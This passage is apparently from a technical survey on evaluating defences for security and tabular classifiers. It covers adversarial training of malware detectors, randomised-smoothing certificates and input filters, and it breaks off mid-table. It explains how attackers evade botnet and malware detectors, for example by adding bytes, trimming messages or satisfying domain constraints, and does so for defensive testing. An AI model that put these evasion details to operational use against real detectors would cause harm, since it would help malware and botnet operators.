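Feature-row training gave 57 to 71 per cent of the benefit of realistic training on the two structural detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, and slightly more benefit than realistic training on numerical PDFRate. Holding a few features fixed closed most of the gap on SL2013 and all of it on Hidost. It also improved performance on clean files, where plain feature-row training had noticeably weakened detection at low false-alarm rates.

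These features are hard to guess. A standard statistical method selected eight features for SL2013, but only three were conserved, because many features that predict malware well are easy to change. Malicious PDFs often lack an author's name, for instance, but an attacker can add one. Expert judgement had mixed results. Fixing only the JavaScript-related features raised SL2013 to 100 per cent but Hidost to only 53 per cent. The definition also covers only yes-or-no features. For numerical data, the nearest equivalent is a limit in one direction, such as the CTU rule against removing connections.

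### Training on one realistic attack

The 95.24 per cent for the AIMED-trained forest comes from training and testing on the same attack. AIMED changed the same 266 features in every file, so the forest may have learned to recognise AIMED's edits without becoming more robust in general.

Tong and colleagues found this kind of failure when they tried other attacks on the PDF detectors that had withstood EvadeML. Most of the detectors trained on EvadeML stopped none of the attacks from MalGAN, which uses a neural network to choose features to add. Detectors trained on feature rows with conserved features stopped every one. This test favours the second group, because the team applied MalGAN to feature rows without building the PDFs. But a simpler attack, which puts malicious scripts into harmless documents, used real files and also defeated most of the EvadeML-trained detectors.

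A detector can keep this wider robustness even when an attacker gets around the conserved features. The team replaced the names of important PDF commands with equivalent codes that PDFRate's feature extractor could not read. A detector using only the conserved features missed every file, but the detector trained on feature rows with those features held fixed still caught 98 per cent.

Results on raw program files are more favourable to realistic training. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers* (2023), Lucas, Pai and colleagues trained MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's bytes directly. They used three attacks meant to keep the program working. IPR rewrites instructions in equivalent forms, Disp moves code and fills the gap with instructions that do nothing, and Kreuk adds bytes to the end of the file.

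The next table gives attack success on 100 malicious files, so lower is better. The last column is the share of unaltered malware that each model detects when it wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless files.

| Training examples | Disp | IPR | Kreuk | Malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90 | 26 | 84 | 96.1 |
| Disp, ten passes | 9 | | | 94.6 |
| IPR, ten passes | | 7 | | 95.2 |
| Kreuk, adding 1% to the file | | | 30 | 90.1 |
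| all three attacks | 14 | 13 | 21 | 91.2 |

Some protection carried over to attacks absent from training. On average, training on Disp alone lowered the success rate of IPR from 26 to 15 per cent and that of Kreuk from 84 to 65 per cent. The model trained on all three attacks also did better against a set of unfamiliar file changes, with a robust accuracy of 49 per cent compared with 23 per cent for the original model. Five of the seven kinds of change in that set sometimes break the program, so this result is only partly about realistic attacks.

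Lucas and colleagues also tested realism separately from the search for harmful changes. They first trained on working files with random changes of the same kinds. This lowered Disp's success only from 90 to 78 per cent and Kreuk's from 84 to 79, and did not reduce IPR's. They then trained on files produced by Greedy, an attack that overwrites the 1 per cent of bytes that most influence the model and usually breaks the program. This cut the success of Disp, IPR and Kreuk by 26, 16 and 36 per cent.

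Training on broken files that exploited the model's weaknesses therefore helped more than training on working files with random changes. This fits the idea that training examples need to target what the real attack targets, since Disp and Kreuk also insert bytes chosen for their effect on the model. But Greedy training lowered malware detection from 96 to 86 per cent, a larger drop than training on the working attacks caused. Allowing Greedy to overwrite 3 or 5 per cent of the file made the real attacks more successful than before. A follow-up by Lucas, Lin and colleagues, *Training Robust ML-based Raw-Binary Malware Detectors in Hours, not Months*, describes Greedy training as faster and promising but far less effective.

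Shortening the realistic attack was a better way to save time. Training on examples from a single pass of Disp, which took 28 seconds per file, lowered the attack's success rate from 90 to 30 per cent. Ten passes took 101 seconds and lowered it to 9 per cent, even though the final test allowed up to 200 passes. Training on Disp or Kreuk examples that added 1 per cent to the file also helped against versions that added 5 per cent. Such training still takes a lot of hardware and time. The team ran more than 140 attack processes on 13 servers, and one pass through the training data took between one and ten days.

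### A pilot test before choosing

No property measured so far reliably predicts whether training on unrealistic examples, which are faster to generate, will protect a particular detector, so a developer has to try both realistic and unrealistic examples on a small scale. The numbers below assume a realistic attack that takes 45 seconds per object.

1. Choose 40 malicious objects for training and 200 others for testing. Tong and colleagues raised SL2013 from 16 to 96 per cent using only 40 PDFs, though it took ten rounds of attacking and retraining. Ten rounds on 40 objects take five hours.

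2. Check that the altered objects still do their job. For software, compare what the original and altered programs do when they run, as Scano and colleagues did with Android apps. Ready-made collections can provide extra material. Košťál and Jureček (2026), in *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, released about 78,000 altered Windows files. They don't replace an attack on the developer's own detector, because files that evade one model may not evade another.

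3. Label every altered object as malicious. In an experiment by Košťál and Jureček, mislabelled adversarial files making up 0.5 per cent of the training data raised the evasion rate from 26.1 to 92.8 per cent.

4. Train four copies of the detector. One has ordinary training, one adds cheap examples and one adds the same number of realistic examples. The fourth adds the same number of unaltered malicious objects. It shows how much of any gain comes simply from giving the detector more malware.

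5. Set the cut-off of each copy so that all four wrongly flag the same share of legitimate inputs.

6. Run the realistic attack afresh against each copy. Reusing objects that evaded the original detector would make the other copies look too strong. With 200 objects and four copies, this takes ten hours. Then repeat the test with a realistic attack that works differently and played no part in training.

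7. Compare the copies object by object. Suppose the realistic copy stops 20 attacks that the cheap copy misses, and the cheap copy stops 10 that the realistic one misses. The difference is 10, with a standard error of about √30, or 5.5, so it could be due to chance. A sample of 200 can reveal a gap like the one between 62 and 96 per cent on SL2013, but not one of two or three points.

If the copy trained on unrealistic examples matches the copy trained on realistic ones under both attacks, the developer can use unrealistic examples for full-scale training and keep the realistic attacks for periodic tests. If it gains only part of the benefit, the developer can next try holding constant the features that the attacker must leave unchanged, then repeat the pilot. If it gains nothing, more of the same examples are unlikely to help. The developer should then compare which features the two attacks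 change and, if they differ widely, train on a shortened version of the realistic attack. If the copy trained on realistic examples does well only against the attack it trained on, the full training set needs examples from several attacks.

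## Testing certified defences

A failed attack doesn't prove that a model is safe. A certified defence supplies a proof for each row, called a certificate, that no change within a stated set will alter the model's prediction. Certified accuracy at a given size of change is the share of rows that the model classifies correctly and whose certificates cover every change up to that size.

If the certified set includes every valid change within the attacker's budget, the true robust accuracy lies between two figures that an evaluator can measure:

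certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack.

Accuracy measured under attack may be higher than the model's true robust accuracy because the attack missed adversarial examples, and certified accuracy may be lower because the proof is conservative. When features depend on one another, the set of changes covered by a certificate often includes some that are impossible and omits some that an attacker could make.

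### From a majority vote to a radius

Randomised smoothing gives any classifier f a certificate. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every feature, runs f on many noisy copies of each input and returns the class that f predicts most often. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the strongest possible guarantee for Gaussian noise in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

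Suppose there are two classes and f classifies a noisy copy of the row x correctly with probability p, where p is above one half. An attacker who changes x by δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. Whether this changes the vote depends on where f makes its mistakes. The evaluator doesn't know where they are, so the proof assumes the arrangement of mistakes that most helps the attacker.

1. Measure each copy's position along the direction of δ, with the original row at 0. The positions follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation σ.
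2. In the worst case, f is right about every copy below some position and wrong about every copy above it, so the attacker moves straight towards the mistakes. Since f is right about a share p of the copies, the dividing position is σΦ⁻¹(p). Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.
3. The attacker's change moves the mean to ‖δ‖, the length of δ. The share of copies that f still gets right is Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ).
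4. The vote stays correct while this share is above one half, which means while ‖δ‖ is less than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and R is 0.64, so no change shorter than 0.64 can alter the vote. Cohen and colleagues also proved that p alone cannot support a larger guarantee, because any change longer than R flips the vote of some classifier with the same p.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so the evaluator estimates it from samples and uses a lower confidence bound. If f classifies 90 of 100 copies correctly, the 99.9 per cent lower bound is 77.5 per cent and the radius falls to 0.38. With 90,000 of 100,000 correct, the bound is 89.7 per cent and the radius is 0.63. Even if f classifies all 100,000 correctly, the radius cannot exceed 3.8σ.

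Stronger noise allows larger certified radii but hides information that the classifier needs. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49 per cent of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67 per cent. At a radius of 3.0, they needed four times as much noise and certified only 12 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 44 per cent. They point out that high-resolution images tolerate more noise before their content disappears. A loan record with 28 features has no extra resolution, so image results are a poor guide to how much accuracy a lender would lose by smoothing.

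### The botnet flow inside the ball

The flow in the earlier example has 100 connections, 500 bytes per connection and 50,000 bytes in total. We scale it by dividing the number of connections by 100 and both byte counts by 10,000, and assume that a smoothed detector certifies the scaled flow to a radius of 0.64.

| Change | New row | Length | Possible? | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 more connections, nothing else | (120, 500, 50,000) | 0.20 | no | yes |
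| 20 more connections and their bytes | (120, 500, 60,000) | 1.02 | yes | no |
| 12 more connections and their bytes | (112, 500, 56,000) | 0.61 | yes | yes |
| Messages trimmed to 440 bytes | (100, 440, 44,000) | 0.60 | yes | yes |

The certificate holds against every constrained attack inside the ball because it covers all rows there, valid or not. An operator who trims messages to 440 bytes therefore cannot evade detection. But opening 13 more connections of 500 bytes each takes the operator outside the ball, where the certificate does not apply. The certificate does cover up to 64 extra connections that carry no bytes, although no botnet could send them.

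Almost all of the ball consists of such impossible rows, because the ball is three-dimensional and the rows that satisfy total bytes = connections × bytes per connection form a curved two-dimensional surface inside it. This affects the certificate in two ways.

A weakness reduces the certified radius even if only impossible rows can exploit it. The made-up rule from earlier flags a flow when its total bytes exceed 450 times its number of connections. If the botnet's messages cannot shrink below 500 bytes, the rule flags every flow the botnet can produce. An impossible flow of 111 connections and 49,800 bytes would pass, however, and the nearest impossible row that passes is 0.108 away in the rescaled units. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing doesn't change the decisions of a linear rule, such as this one, and that its certificate reaches exactly to the decision boundary. The certified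 radius is therefore 0.108, even though no attacker in this example can evade the detector.

The noise also creates impossible rows that the classifier has to label. With σ = 0.5, the noise added to bytes per connection has a standard deviation of 5,000 bytes, so when the true value is 500, 46 per cent of the noisy copies have a negative connection size. The classifier has to learn to recognise botnets from such copies, which is likely to reduce its accuracy on real traffic.

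A developer can avoid part of this waste because the proof places no conditions on f. Features that the attacker cannot change need no noise, and the certificate then covers changes to the remaining features only. f can also begin by recomputing any feature that an equation determines. For the botnet flow, the developer adds noise only to connections and bytes per connection, rounds the results to possible values and multiplies them to obtain the total. Adding 20 connections is then a change of length 0.2, however much it alters the total. This change falls inside the radius if p is still 0.9, but p may well change because the total now varies with both noisy features. This approach handles equations but not, by itself, inequalities such as "the hostname is no longer than the address".

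### Counting changed features

Gaussian noise has no natural meaning for a categorical feature. In *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) instead keep each feature with probability α and otherwise replace it with a different value chosen at random. Their certificate covers every row that differs from the original in at most r features, however large each difference is.

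For example, with yes-or-no features and α = 0.8, changing one feature makes any particular noisy copy at most 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as likely as before, so the share of wrong votes can at most quadruple. If fewer than 12.5 per cent of votes were wrong before the change, fewer than half are wrong after it. A vote of more than 87.5 per cent therefore certifies the row against one changed feature. Two changes raise the factor to 16 and the required vote to 96.9 per cent, and three raise them to 64 and 99.2 per cent.

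On black-and-white images of handwritten digits, Lee and colleagues certified 92.1 per cent of images against one changed pixel, 77.4 per cent against two and 9.7 per cent against seven. They then tried every possible change of one or two pixels and found true robust accuracies of 95.4 and 92.6 per cent, so the certified figures were about 3 and 15 points too low. The certificate underestimates robustness because it has to hold for every classifier with the same vote, including ones far more fragile than the model under test.

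Guarantees that use the model's structure can be much less conservative than general ones. Lee and colleagues trained smoothed decision trees on molecules described by 1,024 yes-or-no features. They let each feature appear only once in a tree, so they could calculate the worst change exactly. For one changed feature, the exact guarantee on the predicted probability differed from the general one by 0.358 on average.

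Certificates that limit the number of features changed suit an attacker who can make a few drastic edits, such as an applicant who lies on two fields of a form. They work poorly when features depend on each other, because one action can change many of them. Each botnet connection changes at least two features, and AIMED's edits to Windows programs changed 266, far more than any of these certificates cover.

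### Separate limits for additions and deletions

Many security features are yes-or-no flags, and most are 0 for any given file. If the noise flipped each flag with a probability of only 1 per cent, a program described by 20,000 flags would gain about 200 false 1s. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, use separate probabilities for turning 0s into 1s and 1s into 0s. Their certificate has separate limits for the numbers of flags an attacker adds and deletes.

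The tests mainly used networks of linked items. The next table gives the average largest certified radius for changes to the yes-or-no attributes of items in one such network, Cora-ML. The first row is the scheme of Lee and colleagues, which treats changes from no to yes and from yes to no alike.

| Chance that a 0 becomes 1 | Chance that a 1 becomes 0 | Deletions certified | Additions certified |
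|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 2.03 | 2.03 |
| 1% | 60% | 9.99 | 3.38 |
| 1% | 80% | 12.65 | 4.94 |
| 0% | 80% | 18.66 | 2.14 |

Clean accuracy differed by at most 2 per cent between the noise levels in their tests. The largest gains are for deletions, but malware authors find it safer to add function calls than to remove them, so the right-hand column is the relevant one for such attackers. A certificate for about five additions gives little protection against someone who can copy a block of harmless code into a program. A monotone classifier, whose score cannot fall when a feature is added, can withstand any number of additions by design.

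Bojchevski and colleagues also cut the calculation time from four days to 2.5 milliseconds for images with 256 possible values per pixel, not counting the time to run the votes, while obtaining the same certified accuracies as Lee and colleagues. The method is fast only with few noise levels, because its running time grows exponentially with the number of different flip probabilities, according to *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022). An evaluator can therefore group features by how easily the attacker can change them and give each of a few groups its own noise level, but doing this for each of several hundred features is impractical.

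### Loans with numbers and categories

A loan application mixes amounts with categories such as the purpose of the loan. *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) certifies robustness to changes in both kinds of feature at once for a model made of decision stumps, which are trees with a single split. The model averages its stumps' outputs and compares the result with 0.5.

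Each stump uses one feature, so if the noise is independent between features, the outputs of stumps that use different features are independent too. The method groups the stumps by feature and combines the groups one at a time, which gives the exact distribution of the model's output under noise. Because this requires no sampling, the certificate holds with certainty instead of with 99.9 per cent confidence. Certifying about 2,000 images with more than 500 stumps took 1.2 seconds.

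The method adds no noise to categorical features. For each one, it calculates how far the worst value could push the output towards the wrong class. If the attacker may change r₀ categorical features, the method adds up the r₀ largest effects and shifts the distribution by that total before computing the radius for the numerical features.

The next table shows certified accuracy in per cent for census records (Adult) and credit applications (Credit). Each figure weights both classes equally, and the radius is an L2 distance over the numerical features.

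| Data | Clean | Radius 0.5, no categories | Any one category | Radius 0.5 and one category | Radius 0.5 and two categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 77.5 | 68.1 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 37.5 |
| Credit | 74.1 | 67.3 | 52.7 | 41.7 | 23.8 |

A model that gave every applicant the same answer would score 50 per cent in every column, since no attack could change its output. On Credit, the certified accuracy for a radius of 0.5 and one category is below that. A detector that flags everything would have a certified accuracy of 100 per cent on the critical class at any radius, so the evaluator needs the clean accuracy of each class beside the certified figure. This matters especially for smoothing because the noise can affect some classes more than others, as *RS-Del* (2023) points out.

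The joint certificate suits a change such as extending a loan from 36 to 60 months, if the model stores the term as a category. The new term counts as one changed category, and the drop in the instalment from 332.14 to 222.44 counts towards the numerical radius. But the certificate also covers the new term with the old instalment, a combination no lender would produce. It does not cover any application with more than r₀ changed categories, even if an applicant could change them all by ticking different boxes.

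Restricting the model to stumps also means that it sums single-feature effects, so it cannot represent interactions between features, such as a high value being suspicious for one kind of customer and reassuring for another. The method extends to single trees but not to arbitrary ensembles of trees.

### Verifying trees with the rules included

Smoothing is conservative, so it may fail to certify a robust row. An exact verifier determines whether any change in the stated set alters the prediction. Kantchelian and colleagues wrote one for tree ensembles as a mixed-integer program, and Lee and colleagues note that the same approach works for neural networks with piecewise-linear units.

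As noted earlier for trees, these verifiers also accept linear domain constraints. For the botnet whose messages cannot shrink below 500 bytes, the rule is

total bytes ≥ 500 × connections.

Adding this one line would let a solver prove that no valid row evades the hypothetical detector at any budget, rather than only at budgets up to 0.108.

For a single tree, the evaluator doesn't need a solver to see how the rules help. Each leaf corresponds to a box of feature values, and the smallest evasive change is the distance from the row to the nearest box with the wrong label. Suppose such a box requires at least 110 connections, at least 500 bytes per connection and a total below 50,000 bytes. No flow can be in it, because 110 × 500 is 55,000, so the verifier can discard the leaf. This test uses the product itself, so it needs no logarithms. If a box does contain valid rows, the verifier should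 measure the distance to the nearest valid row, not to the edge of the box.

Ensembles are harder to verify because a row reaches one leaf in every tree. Horváth and colleagues note that exact verification of tree ensembles is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. They describe it as intractable in most settings under norms such as L2. A 2020 approximate method by Y. Wang, Zhang and colleagues uses the distances from the row to the leaves of all the trees, but it gave much weaker results on tree ensembles than on stumps.

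Faster methods exist when the budget limits each feature separately (p = ∞). Horváth and colleagues explain that these methods work because each feature can then move independently of the others. A domain constraint removes that independence, as a shared L2 budget does. The fast certificates remain correct because they cover every valid row and some invalid ones, but they cannot use the constraint to certify a larger change.

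In 2019, Cohen and colleagues wrote that nobody had shown exact verification working on neural networks with more than about 100,000 activations. Many tabular detectors are smaller than that, so exact verification with the constraints included is worth trying first. If the solver times out on some rows, the evaluator should count them as undecided.

### Network traffic

Traffic features have very different scales and meanings, so a certificate with the same radius for every feature suits them badly. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains that Gaussian noise of equal strength in every direction certifies only L2 balls, while uneven noise can certify stretched regions. In *BARS* (2023), Wang, Wang and colleagues apply this to traffic by learning how much noise each feature can tolerate before noisy copies of an input reach the decision boundary.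 The resulting certificate has a separate radius for each feature.

They tested it on Kitsune, which learns only from normal traffic and flags departures from it, on CADE, which detects traffic of unfamiliar kinds, and on ACID, which sorts malicious traffic into classes. They report that it gave tighter guarantees than existing methods on all three systems and took 99 per cent less time on average than exact certification.

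*BARS* summarises each certified region by the average of its radii, which can hide a small radius for a feature the attacker controls. If a flow has a radius of 0.1 for the number of connections and 0.9 for a feature the attacker cannot influence, the average is 0.5. Each radius also applies only when its feature changes alone. In a stretched ball with three features, an attacker who moves all three in proportion to their radii leaves the region after 58 per cent of each radius. Real changes to traffic move several features together, so the evaluator has to test the combined change against the region itself. Separate radii do not keep connections and total bytes consistent either.

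*CertTA* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) considers attackers who change the traffic itself by padding packets, delaying them or inserting dummy packets. The paper describes its method as applicable to different model designs and ways of representing a flow. Defining the allowed perturbations by these actions is closer to a realistic threat model than using a ball of feature values, because features recomputed from altered packets always agree with one another. An evaluator should still check which other actions the attacker can take. For instance, the operator who trims messages to 440 bytes removes data instead of padding it, and another might split one flow between several machines.

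### Bytes added to programs

A detector that reads raw bytes needs a different measure of change, because inserting one byte at the start of a file shifts every later byte. *RS-Del* certifies robustness within a given edit distance, which is the number of single bytes that the attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. It deletes bytes at random to make shortened copies of the file, classifies each copy with MalConv, and combines the results by vote.

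Insertions show why the noise must be strong. Suppose the noise deletes each byte with probability q and the attacker inserts k bytes. With probability qᵏ, the noise deletes all k inserted bytes and leaves an ordinary noisy copy of the original file. If f classifies every noisy copy of the original correctly, the vote is safe whenever qᵏ exceeds one half. For k = 128, q must be about 99.5 per cent, which leaves around 50 bytes of a 10,000-byte program.

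Even so, the 2023 experiments certified changes of up to 128 bytes without a significant loss of detection accuracy. For a 10-kilobyte program, such a certificate covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ files. That number is a poor measure of protection because random edits usually break a program, so most of those files presumably wouldn't run.

Realistic attacks on programs are often much larger than the certified radius. In the 2023 experiments by Lucas and colleagues, the Kreuk attack added 1 per cent to a file. A radius of 128 bytes covers this only for files of up to 12,800 bytes. In a one-megabyte program, the same attack adds about 10,000 bytes. *RS-Del* reports that its method also helped against published attacks well beyond the certified radius, but this protection is an experimental result without a proof.

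### Comparing the certificate with the threat model

The evaluator should start with the attacker's actions rather than the certificate's radius, applying the actions in the threat model to each test row, recomputing the features and checking whether the result is inside that row's certified set. The evaluation should report how much of each action the certificate covers, such as 12 extra connections or 64 bytes trimmed from each message. A security team can then judge whether a botnet operator would stop at 12 connections, which it could not do from a radius of 0.64.

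A certificate's radius must be in the same units as the constrained attack's budget. A radius of at least 0.5 guarantees that an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 will fail, but only if both use the same scaling and encode categories the same way. Switching a one-hot encoded category moves the input an L2 distance of 1.41, which exceeds that budget, but the switch counts as one change if the category is treated as a single feature.

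The evaluator also has to check which model is in use. The guarantee applies to the smoothed model, so someone who deploys the original classifier to save time has no certificate. Using fewer noisy copies at deployment also weakens the guarantee. In the row with p = 0.9 and a change of length 0.60, only 53 per cent of noisy copies still get the right class in the worst case. A vote of about 100 copies would give the wrong answer roughly a quarter of the time, while a vote of 10,000 would almost never do so.

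### Attacking inside the certified set

No attack should succeed inside the certified set, so any success there points to a mistake. The evaluator should drop the domain constraints when testing this. The proof also covers impossible rows, so one that flips the vote is equally good evidence of an error, and unconstrained attacks are much faster. PGD can follow the average gradient over many noisy copies of the row. When a certificate limits the number of changed features, the evaluator can often try every change to one or two features, as Lee and colleagues did with images.

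A linear classifier makes a good first check because the right answer is known. For the made-up detector, a correct program with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies should return a radius of about 0.10, slightly below the true distance of 0.108. A program that returns 0.12 has a bug, and an attack that cannot flip the decision just beyond 0.108 is too weak to test anything else.

When an attack succeeds inside the set, the evaluator should repeat the vote with fresh noise and more copies, since a close vote can go wrong by chance. Certificates can also be invalid by chance, up to about 10 in 10,000 at 99.9 per cent confidence. More failures than that suggest an error in the program. Likely causes are using the estimated p instead of its lower bound, applying noise before the features are rescaled, or choosing the predicted class and estimating p from the same samples. Rounding is another possible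 cause. Lee and colleagues warn that computing their certificate with logarithms of very small probabilities introduces errors of unknown size, so they use exact whole-number arithmetic.

### Attacking outside it

For inputs that are not certified, the evaluator runs an attack on the smoothed model at the budget in the threat model, and keeps the attack within the domain constraints because a real attacker must obey them. Suppose that in a test on 1,000 botnet flows, the certificate covers the whole budget for 520 flows and the attack evades detection with 270 others. The remaining 210 are undecided, so the true robust accuracy is between 52 and 73 per cent. A stronger attack or a tighter proof could narrow that range.

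This test takes much more computation than attacking an ordinary model. A genetic search that tries 10,000 altered versions of a row, with 1,000 noisy copies of each, runs the base classifier 10 million times. Testers can reduce this by using fewer copies during the search and running the full vote only on apparent successes. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) suggests a stricter check, computing a certificate for the altered row. If the smoothed model assigns the wrong class to everything within some radius of that row, the evasion did not depend on which noisy copies were sampled.

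The evaluator also has to choose the budget carefully, since no attack exists at a very small distance and almost any attack works at a very large one. For the botnet, the evaluator could start with 13 extra connections, the first number the certificate doesn't cover, and add more until the flows evade detection or the operator would have no reason to open more.

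## Testing defences that reject or restrict inputs

Some defences use the structure of the data instead of proofs or extra training. They reject rows that look wrong, or they choose the model's features so that the attacker's changes help less. These defences are easy to overrate, because an attack that does not adapt to the defence fails for a trivial reason. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen defences from three leading machine-learning conferences, even though earlier evaluations of those defences had included attempts at adaptive attacks. Some of their methods worked on several defences, but no single method would have been enough for all thirteen.

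Suppose a system computes a suspicion score s for each row and refuses any row whose score exceeds a cut-off t. A successful attack must then find a row x′ with

f(x′) ≠ y, s(x′) ≤ t, ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and x′ ⊨ Ω.

An attack that leaves out the second condition tests whether the filter stops someone who has never heard of it.

### Refusing rows that break a constraint

The simplest filter checks each incoming row against the constraints and rejects any row that breaks one. It stops an unconstrained attack that submits the impossible flow (120, 500, 50,000). But the botnet operator who trims messages to 440 bytes produces (100, 440, 44,000), which satisfies every constraint and passes through to the classifier.

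If the rules are correct, the filter changes no decision on a valid row. The robust accuracy of the filtered system is therefore R(valid changes), the same value that a constrained attack measures on the unfiltered classifier. On the 2021 CTU network, for example, the filter would have stopped every attack generated by PGD and none generated by the genetic search. A developer who presents the PGD figure as the benefit of the filter has only measured how many impossible rows PGD produces.

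A filter that rejects inputs with inconsistent feature values is still useful where an attacker enters the values directly, as on a loan form. Features computed from real network traffic always satisfy the arithmetic relations between them, so a violation there points to a software fault rather than an attack.

In *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*, Sheatsley and colleagues argue that a vigilant system could discard rows that break the rules, but in their experiments they tried to repair such rows instead. They ran PGD on network connections described by 11 features and phishing pages described by 10. After more than ten steps, at least 60 per cent of the altered rows broke a learned rule, and in the worst case 82 per cent did. A solver then tried to make each of these rows valid by changing up to a fifth of its features. If the solver failed, as it did for about 40 per cent of the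 phishing examples, they counted the row as correctly classified. This procedure restored 34 points of accuracy on the phishing data.

That gain depends on the attack. Sheatsley and colleagues also built an attack that changes only the most influential feature at each step. After ten steps, no more than 10 per cent of its outputs broke a rule, compared with nearly 60 per cent for PGD, and the solver could repair almost all of those that did. The same filter would therefore look several times weaker against an attack that disturbs fewer relations, even if that attack was not designed to satisfy the rules.

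The adaptive attack includes the filter's rules in its objective, with the same tolerances, and counts only rows that the filter accepts. The search should be allowed to pass through invalid rows, because Sheatsley and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that keeping the row valid at every step sometimes confined the search to small, isolated regions around the original input.

### Genuine inputs that the filter refuses

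A learned rule set usually contains some false rules, which restrict a real attacker but also reject real inputs. A filter can protect against feasible attacks only by rejecting rows that could exist, so the tester should measure protection and false rejections together.

Sheatsley and colleagues learned rules from training data alone and applied them to unseen test rows. The rules rejected 401 network connections (1.7 per cent) and 14 rows of phishing data (0.45 per cent). Some of the rejected connections may have been attacks, since the test set contains both attacks and legitimate traffic. On a network with a million connections a day, a 1.7 per cent rejection rate would mean 17,000 rejections daily. The 5,000 mined rules that Ben-Tov and colleagues chose for their bank data would reject nearly 12 per cent of real customers.

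The attack experiments used a different rule set, learned from all the data including the test rows, so no unaltered row could violate it. For the network data, this set had 5,330 rules, compared with 5,874 learned from the training rows alone. If the rest of the procedure was the same, the test rows contradicted about 9 per cent of the rules that a deployed filter would have used. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest using violations to select traffic for an analyst and treating a rising violation rate as a sign that normal traffic has changed, both of which are safer than automatic blocking.

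### Adding relations for the attacker to satisfy

In their 2021 paper, Simonetto and colleagues tried giving the attacker more constraints to satisfy. They took pairs of important features that the attacker can change and added a yes-or-no flag for each pair:

f_e = (x₁ ≥ mean₁) XOR (x₂ ≥ mean₂).

XOR ("exclusive or") gives 1 when exactly one of the two statements is true. They then trained the model with the flags as extra inputs and added the rule that each flag must match its definition.

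Suppose the average flow in the training data has 110 connections and 55,000 bytes. The original botnet flow, with 100 connections and 50,000 bytes, is below both averages, so its flag is 0. An altered flow with 112 connections of 480 bytes each has 53,760 bytes. It is above the average for connections but below the average for bytes, so the flag must change to 1, which may push the model's prediction back towards "botnet".

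To limit the number of flags, the team used the largest group of features whose pairs number fewer than a quarter of the original columns. LCLD has 47 columns, so they used five features and ten flags. They report, without giving figures, that the augmented models performed about as well as before on unaltered data. The table shows the percentage of rows on which their genetic search, MoEvA2, succeeded.

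| Model | No defence | Adversarial retraining | Added flags | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD, neural network | 97.48 | 82.00 | 80.43 | 77.43 |
| CTU, neural network | 100.00 | 0.80 | 0.00 | not tested |
| LCLD, random forest | 41.51 | 3.90 | 19.73 | 0.77 |
| CTU, random forest | 5.41 | 4.67 | 6.63 | 4.67 |
| Malware, random forest | 39.30 | 37.69 | 28.52 | 28.98 |
| URL, random forest | 31.89 | 22.14 | 20.99 | 15.94 |

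Simonetto and colleagues conclude that the flags are as effective as adversarial retraining. That is a fair conclusion for the two networks, but not for the forests. On the LCLD forest, the search succeeded five times as often against the flags as against retraining, and on the CTU forest, the flags made the model slightly easier to evade.

### Whether the gain survives a repair step

A deployed system computes the flag from the other columns, so the attacker never submits it and the flag always matches its definition. The added rule therefore hinders a search program that treats the flag as a separate column, but not one that recomputes the flag after every change, as CAPGD's repair step does for features defined by equations.

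Some of the published gain seems to come from an obstacle of this kind. On the LCLD network without flags, MoEvA2 fooled the model on 99.90 per cent of loans when rule violations were ignored, and on 97.48 per cent when rows had to be valid. With the flags, these rates fell to 93.33 and 80.43 per cent. Valid successes therefore fell by 17 points, about 6.5 because the model was harder to fool at all and 10.5 because the search more often failed to fool it while satisfying the rules. A repair step would directly address the second part.

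The perturbation budget may also have inflated the result. The LCLD experiments limited the L2 distance to 0.2, but changing a flag from 0 to 1 moves a row by at least 1. If the distance included the flags, an attack could not change any flag and stay within the budget. This would also explain why CPGD's success rate on LCLD fell from 9.85 per cent to zero although it already had a repair function. In the 2021 version, CPGD repaired the row first and then shrank the whole change to fit the budget, which would reduce a flag changed from 0 to 1 to 0.2 or less.

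Simonetto and colleagues did not test CAPGD on models with added flags in 2024, so we can only infer whether the gain from its repair step persists there. The step strengthened CAPGD mainly on LCLD, where equations define several columns, which suggests that much of the gain might disappear.

A tester can settle the question for a particular model by recomputing the flags before scoring each candidate row and measuring distance only on the columns that the attacker supplies. Gradients don't capture the jump when a flag changes, but five features give only 32 combinations of "above average" and "below average". The flags are constant within each combination, so a gradient attack can search the combinations one at a time. CTU would need 19 features, which give more than 500,000 combinations, so a genetic search is more suitable there.

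The search also takes longer against defended models. On the LCLD network, MoEvA2 needed about 100 generations to reach a success rate that took 12 against the original. On CTU it ran for 1,000 generations, about as many as it needed to break the undefended network completely. The zero success rate against the augmented network may therefore mean that the attack needed more generations.

### Detecting unusual combinations

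A detector learns what ordinary rows look like and rejects rows that are too far from them, even if they satisfy every domain constraint. The Mahalanobis distance and the density ratio introduced earlier can both serve as its score.

A made-up lending example shows why this may not stop an evasion. As before, income and loan amount are measured in standard deviations from the mean and have a correlation of 0.9. The lender's model refuses anyone whose loan amount exceeds their income by more than 0.5, and a detector rejects any row with a Mahalanobis distance above 3.

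| Application | Income | Loan | Model | Distance | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
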